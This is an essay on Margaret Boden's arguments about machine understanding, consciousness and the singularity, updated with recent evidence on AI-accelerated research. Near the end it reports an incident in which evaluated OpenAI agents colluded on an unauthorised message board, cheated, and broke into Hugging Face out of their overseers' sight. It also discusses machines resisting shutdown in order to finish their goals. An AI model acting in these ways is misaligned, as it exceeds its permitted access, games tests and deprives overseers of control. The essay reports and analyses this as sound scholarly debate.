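Boden wrote that no robot could neatly fold a slippery satin dress, though some could fold a rectangular towel by following step-by-step instructions. She added that AI researchers had barely considered why your head goes into a T-shirt before your arms. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested a robot on 11 kinds of laundry, including jeans and button-up shirts, and allowed it up to 500 seconds per item. After the robot had practised, with people correcting its mistakes, it got through more than twice as much of this laundry in the same time and failed about half as often. Robots can therefore now handle ordinary clothes, but the test did not include a satin dress,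 so that part of Boden's challenge still stands.

In the interview Boden set a test of both sight and language. She doubted that any system could see what was special about the goal David Beckham scored from his own half in 1996, or find the words for it. (She remembered the opponents as Crystal Palace, but they were Wimbledon, who played at Palace's ground.) A viewer has to notice that the goalkeeper is off his line, and know that players hardly ever try such a shot and almost never score. Language models can now find the words easily, but it is harder to judge whether a model can see what was special. In 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.8 per cent on Video-MME, a set of questions about videos. But Beckham's goal is so famous that a model could recognise it and repeat what people have written about it, so an equally strange goal from an obscure match would be a fairer test.

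### Passing for human

Boden does not attach much importance to the Turing test. In 1950 Alan Turing suggested that if a computer could pass for a person often enough in five minutes of typed conversation, there would be no reason to deny that it could think. She says he meant this partly as a joke and described it to a friend as propaganda. In 2014 a program posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy reportedly fooled 33 per cent of its questioners, above the 30 per cent Turing mentioned, but people excuse many mistakes from a child writing in a foreign language.

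Language models can pass for human without that excuse. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program, then say which was which. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, the judges took it for the human 73 per cent of the time.

Philosophers often object to such results that a zombie, a being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences, could pass too. Better performance can therefore never show that a machine isn't a zombie. Boden notes that the objection assumes that intelligence requires consciousness and that zombies are possible. Some of the philosophers she discusses deny that zombies are possible.

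### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the machine performs perfectly. He imagines himself in a windowless room, where people pass him slips of paper with squiggles on them. A rule book tells him which squiggles to hand back. The squiggles are Chinese, and he is giving sensible answers to questions, but he doesn't know this. He does what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. He was arguing mainly against Newell and Simon, who held that processing symbols in the right way is all a physical system needs to be intelligent.

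The most common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that Searle is only part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book, do everything in his head and still not understand a word. His critics say that his head would then contain a second system that did understand. Whether people find this reasonable or absurd tends to depend on whether they already think that the mind is a kind of program.

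Boden had replied differently to Searle in *Escaping from the Chinese Room* (1988). In the room, Searle understands the English of the rule book, though not the Chinese symbols. She argued that a computer's instructions are more like the English than the Chinese, because they make things happen in the machine, and that this gives a program at least the beginnings of meaning.

In the *Very Short Introduction*, Boden disputes Searle's claim that people supply all the meaning in a program, so that the same program could equally be about tax or choreography. Her counterexample is a robot with evolved control circuits, one of which detects orientation. Calling that circuit an orientation detector is not arbitrary, since it exists only because detecting orientation helped the robot reach its goal. Something similar is true of the activity for Texas in Claude, which training preserved because it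 helped produce right answers.

But this defence has a drawback. The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that meaning depends on a history of biological evolution, in which case a general AI designed by engineers would understand nothing. Others say a word gets its meaning from its causes, but they struggle to explain what "cow" means when somebody says it with no cow present. Boden finds no theory of meaning that satisfies everyone, and concludes that nobody knows whether a general AI would really understand.

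### Consciousness as a broadcast

Boden separates what consciousness does from what it feels like. Its functions include paying attention, deliberating and reporting one's own thoughts. She sees no reason in principle why a computer couldn't have these functions, and says any truly intelligent general AI would need them.

The model she describes most fully is the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory. In this theory, the brain has many specialised systems that work unconsciously and in parallel, and compete for access to a shared workspace. The winner broadcasts its message to all the others, and Baars identifies the contents of this broadcast with the contents of consciousness. Stan Franklin's group in Memphis turned part of the theory into a program called LIDA. Baars and Franklin say the theory explains how people perceive the look, smell and sound of a cat as one animal,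 and how they avoid the frame problem. No system has to search the whole of memory for relevant information, because each one monitors the broadcasts and responds to anything relevant to its own work.

LIDA doesn't address why any of this should feel like something, which the philosopher David Chalmers calls the hard problem. Boden describes two responses to this problem. Daniel Dennett denies that there is anything to experience beyond the judgements we make about it. When an optical illusion makes you see a pink ring on white paper, there is no pink ring on the page or in your mind, only your judgement that there seems to be one. Sloman thinks that feelings are real states of the very complex virtual machine we call the mind. If either is right, a machine with the right organisation would be conscious in whatever sense we are, and zombies are impossible. Boden is sympathetic to Sloman,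 but she says that almost no one believes the few people who claim to understand this kind of consciousness.

### Does a mind need a metabolism?

Searle thinks that brains produce understanding much as chlorophyll produces photosynthesis, and that metal and silicon obviously can't. Boden doesn't find this obvious, because although it is hard to believe that a tin computer could feel pain, it is just as hard to see how protein produces pain.

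Functionalists go further and hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, a view Hilary Putnam introduced in the 1960s. Pain, for instance, is the state that injury causes and that makes you wince and want it to stop. If surgeons replaced your neurons one by one with chips that responded exactly as the neurons did, you would go on talking and behaving as before, and it is hard to say at which chip your mind would disappear. *Will AI Succeed?*, which defends this side and discusses Boden's definition of AI, argues that real intelligence is probably computable.

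Even a functionalist can't tell from performance alone whether a system thinks. A gigantic table listing a good reply to every possible conversation would pass Turing's test without thinking. The way a system produces its answers matters, so a functionalist would learn more from experiments like the one with Texas and California than from another high score. Boden likes the idea of the mind as a virtual machine, but she admits the strange consequence that the same person could, in principle, exist in several computers at once.

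Her strongest reason for caution is that every mind we know of belongs to a living thing, and living things have a metabolism. In *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1999), she distinguished three meanings of the word. The weakest is simply depending on energy, as any computer does. The second also requires the thing to store and budget its own energy, and a robot that returns to its charger before the battery runs out partly meets this condition. The third requires it to use energy to build and maintain its own body through complex, interconnected exchanges, as a cell does. Boden thinks life requires the third kind. A computer can model such a process in detail, but the model doesn't build or repair the computer.

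Boden thinks that a purely virtual creature cannot be alive because it has no metabolism. If a mind has to be alive, no program has one, however well it writes or proves theorems. A functionalist would reply that hunger and fatigue matter to a mind only through their effects on thought and action, which a program could copy. Boden leaves open whether a virtual creature could have a mind, because nobody has shown that minds must be alive.

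## The book's argument against the singularity

In chapter 7 Boden explains why she doubts that the singularity will come. She accepts that a program could in principle match the human mind, but argues that the practical obstacles are too great.

### The case for an explosion

The argument for the singularity comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who broke codes with Turing during the Second World War. In 1965 he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Boden reports that he later expected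 such machines to destroy us.

An explosion follows only if the improvements don't shrink too quickly. If every machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, the fiftieth successor is over 100 times better than the original. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, every machine in the series is less than 22 per cent better than the first.

Ray Solomonoff, another early AI researcher, gave a version in 1985 that depends on speed. Suppose people take two years to double the speed of computers, and then programs as clever as people take over the work. Each doubling also makes the programs think twice as fast, so the next one takes half as long. Endless doublings would then take only 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. Physical limits would stop the process long before that, but the sum explains why believers expect the change to be sudden.

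In 1993 the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity". He thought governments could not prevent the singularity, and he compared it to the edge of a black hole because nobody could predict what lay beyond it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030 and, by 2045, superhuman AI that would end war, disease, poverty and death. He relied on Moore's law, which Boden states as a yearly doubling in the computing power a dollar buys. At that rate, a dollar buys a million times as much after twenty years.

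### Boden's reply

Boden finds much of this close to absurd, and after describing Kurzweil's plans for merging people with machines she allows that the reader may need a deep breath. But her case doesn't rest on incredulity. It has four premises:

1. More computing power and more data do not supply the missing ideas. Somebody still has to design the virtual machine that the hardware will run.
2. General intelligence needs an understanding of the mind's computational structure. That includes the sense of relevance, and also social and emotional intelligence, which AI researchers had neglected.
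3. Copying a brain does not avoid this problem, because a copy is no use without knowing what the brain computes.
4. Superhuman AI would have to come after human-level general AI.

Boden adds that perhaps nobody will be willing to pay for an artificial human mind. She was thinking mainly of governments, but private investors have since spent far more on AI than she expected anyone to.

In a 2016 Oxford University Press interview, *On the Singularity, emotions, and computer consciousness*, Boden summed up the first premise as "We need powerful ideas, not just powerful hardware". She also said that truly human-level AI would require a complete theory of human psychology. Psychologists are nowhere near having one, so anyone who accepts this condition will think the singularity is a long way off.

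Boden concludes that human-level AI is possible in principle, perhaps without conscious experience, but very unlikely in practice. She admits that sceptics have no decisive argument, that she may be wrong, and that the singularity might still happen after a very long delay. She calls her position a bet. Physics World took the 2016 hardback to say that the singularity would effectively never happen, which is stronger than her own wording. Outside the book she could be nearly as blunt. She called the singularity "nonsense" in the 2016 interview, and told Bealing, in *It is "sheer fantasy" to think AI will ever match an intelligent human* (2018), that she wouldn't be surprised if AI never surpassed people across the board.

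### Copying a brain

Some believers in the singularity hope to do without a theory of the mind by simulating a brain neuron by neuron. Boden takes this idea seriously and devotes a section to it. In 2013 the European Union announced the Human Brain Project, worth about £1 billion, and the United States began a ten-year, $3 billion programme. A German and Japanese team had already simulated 1.73 billion neurons with 10.4 trillion connections, about 1 per cent of a human brain, but their supercomputer took 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity.

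Those figures make Kurzweil's confidence easier to understand. Forty minutes is 2,400 seconds, so simulating a whole brain at its natural speed would take roughly 240,000 times as much computing power, or about 18 doublings. If power doubled every year from 2012, the hardware would be ready in 2030, Kurzweil's date for human-level AI. At the more usual estimate of two years per doubling, it would be ready in 2048. Boden finds it believable that computers will match the brain's raw processing power in the 2020s, but asks what they would be running. The German and Japanese team had connected their neurons at random, so their simulation was a good test of the computer but did nothing that a brain does.

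Her best example is the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Biologists know exactly how these neurons connect, but Boden says they couldn't tell which connections excite the next neuron and which inhibit it. People are much harder to understand this way. Even eating with a knife and fork takes some virtual machines for muscles and cutlery and others for plans, desires and table manners, and she thinks a map of the neurons would reveal none of these. She criticizes the Human Brain Project for starting from anatomy and chemistry and involving few of the scientists who study what the brain is for.

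The example of the worm doesn't quite prove her point, because the problem it shows is a lack of data about the connections, which better measurements could supply. Someone who copies a clock gear by gear can make a working clock without knowing how clocks work. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues did something similar for the fruit fly, without needing a theory of its mind. They simulated more than 125,000 neurons from a wiring diagram and an estimate of which ones excite and which inhibit, and correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in tasting and feeding. But a human brain has around 86 billion neurons and nobody has a complete wiring diagram for it, so this route to the singularity still looks as slow as Boden thought. She was also right that a perfect copy might explain very little about intelligence, though her argument is weaker against people who only want the copy to work.

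### AI that does AI research

Boden's argument assumes that building general intelligence requires an understanding of the mind's structure. The progress of language models counts heavily against this premise. Developers got them to handle a wide range of tasks by training larger networks on more data, and still can't explain in detail how the models work. Boden could reply that a model that proves theorems but has poor social judgement lacks the all-round intelligence she meant.

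Newer evidence bears on her premise about missing ideas. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers studied how much Anthropic's own AI was speeding up its work. They estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used these figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.

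Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of AI progress is more impressive than it sounds. Progress comes partly from using more computing power to train models and partly from better methods. If each used to contribute half and computing power keeps growing as before, better methods have to arrive three times as fast for the total to double. Finding them takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, in a simple model where the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of the work done, tripling the rate takes nine times as much work. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because the easy discoveries get used up first. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put the figure at about 12.

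So people working with AI now produce some of the ideas Boden thought were missing, and they do it much faster than they could without AI. She thought hardware was plentiful and ideas were scarce. If Cotra is right, researchers may soon be short of computing power to test their ideas instead.

The premise that superhuman AI must wait for human-level general AI looks doubtful too. Good's machine was better than people at everything, but his argument depends only on its skill at designing machines. A program that was brilliant at AI research could start an intelligence explosion even if it had no tact and couldn't fold a satin dress. Lifland and colleagues therefore forecast when there will be a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They expect it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow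 down. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

These dates are much less certain than the evidence that AI is speeding up research. As recently as August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expected fast progress most strongly, gave only a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Even his version of the group's model had given a less than 4 per cent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November, and the forecasters say they haven't settled why the model was wrong. In their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had also admitted to "huge weaknesses" in an earlier method, based on the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete. The forecast has moved so far in three months that it could move back. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate it depends on,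 since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Sceptics can also question the step from a faster year to an explosion. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes over whether general AI will transform society are largely philosophical disagreements about how technology changes history, rather than about the technology itself. That fits this case well, since two people could accept every figure in METR's report and still disagree about whether the gains will build on each other or shrink, as in the series that stops short of 22 per cent. Cotra notes that AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the present pace, because discoveries get harder. Boden could therefore still win her bet, but the best support for it is now the possibility of diminishing returns, which she hardly discusses.

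### Machines that don't want anything

In her 2018 interview, Boden gave two reasons why she did not expect machines to take over. The first, which is also the book's argument, was that they would not be intelligent enough. The second was that they would not want to: "They don't want anything, they do what they are designed to do." If the second argument works, it should apply to superhuman machines as well.

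Boden developed the argument the same year in *Robot says*, an essay adapted from a lecture at Cambridge. It begins with a Henry James story about John Marcher, who discovers too late that nobody has ever really mattered to him. Nothing matters to an AI system, she says, because computers cannot have needs or desires. Her New York Times obituary, *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025), quotes her as saying that a computer's goals "are empty of feeling".

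But Boden conceded in the same interview that machines trying to solve our problems "might come up with solutions which don't suit us". In Chapter 7 she explains that if ten things matter in a situation and a program takes account of only six, it may push the other four to extremes. She compares this to a folk tale in which a fisherman wishes for his soldier son to come home, and the son comes home dead. She also describes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine that is told to make paper clips and takes people apart for their atoms, without any hostility toward them.

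The standard answer to Boden builds on such cases. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, and later Bostrom, argued that almost any goal gives a capable planner reasons to gather resources and avoid interference. A chess program cares about nothing, but it protects its queen because losing the queen makes it less likely to win. Even without feelings, a machine that could make plans about the real world would have similar reasons to acquire money, computing power and allies, and to keep people from switching it off before it had finished. The blog post *meh bots* (2018) similarly objected that Boden might not have dealt with the possibility that robots without motives could take over. It also found no convincing account in her lecture of why computers couldn't have motives.

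The best defence of Boden contrasts programs with living things. *Robots won't take over the world because of their lack of emotions*, a summary of her essay, mentions the needs that keep creatures looking for food, warmth and shelter. An animal has these needs whatever it is doing, and they come back however often it satisfies them. A program gets its goal from whoever sets the task, and may have no use for power once the task is over. On this view, the standard answer explains why a machine might resist interruption while it is working, but not why it would keep accumulating power for years. The defence is strongest for short tasks with clear limits, and weaker when people give machines long or open-ended tasks or when training leaves a machine with aims that nobody chose.

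Her second reason was put to the test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's premises before reporting on the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately had used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, according to Greenblatt (2026), and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI did not know this was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

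Nobody had asked the agents to do this, so it is hard to maintain that machines simply "do what they are designed to do". Boden's concession describes the case better, because the agents pursued their goal of doing well in a test in a way that suited neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face. They also found allies and got access to things they weren't supposed to have, much as the standard answer predicts. This was far from an attempt to take over the world. It also doesn't show that the agents wanted anything in Boden's sense, but even if they felt nothing, that didn't protect anyone.

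### What she worried about instead

Boden does not expect AI to take over, but she does expect it to cause plenty of trouble. She supports research on long-term safety, and credits talk of the singularity with drawing attention to dangers that already exist. In 2009 she took part in a meeting in California on how to guide, or even delay, risky AI research, and had the impression that not everyone there cared much about the subject. The mood was far more urgent at a larger meeting in Puerto Rico in 2015, and Elon Musk put up money for safety research.

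Unemployment is one of the main threats she lists. AI had already taken over much routine clerical and warehouse work, and she expected it to reach law, accountancy, medicine and science. Even people who kept their jobs might need less skill to do them, and she wondered how young professionals would learn good judgement if machines did the work they used to practise on. She agreed that new jobs would appear, but told Bealing there would be fewer of them and they would go to people with more education. In the other 2018 interview, Boden doubted that a universal basic income would solve the problem. She didn't see where the money would come from if a few companies held most of the wealth and avoided tax, or how people without work would lead satisfying lives.

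Boden also asks who is responsible when AI does harm. If a driverless car kills a child, the courts could blame the manufacturer, the programmers, the shop that sold the car or the person who chose to use it. Boden points out that some of the programmers may be dead by then. She also foresees people suing doctors or lawyers for failing to use a reliable AI system.

Boden hoped that nobody would ever let a drone choose its own target. She described a false alarm in October 1960, when an American early-warning system recommended a strike on the Soviet Union. The operators ignored it, partly because the Soviets had not been especially belligerent at the United Nations. By her account, a programmer had forgotten about leap years, so the system had the moon's position wrong. The operators had the sense of relevance that she thought machines lacked. She was less confident about who else might get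 such weapons, and mentioned small groups and "crazy individuals".

Companion robots for old people upset Boden most. She had no objection to a robot that played music, but told Bealing that one meant to offer emotional conversation was "a terrible betrayal of someone's human dignity". In Chapter 7 she argues that someone who talks about the death of a child usually wants recognition of their courage or suffering, and that this can only come from another person who understands what human life is like. In 2010 she helped draw up five principles for British roboticists, one of which is that robots are manufactured objects and their makers should not use an illusion of feelings to exploit vulnerable people.
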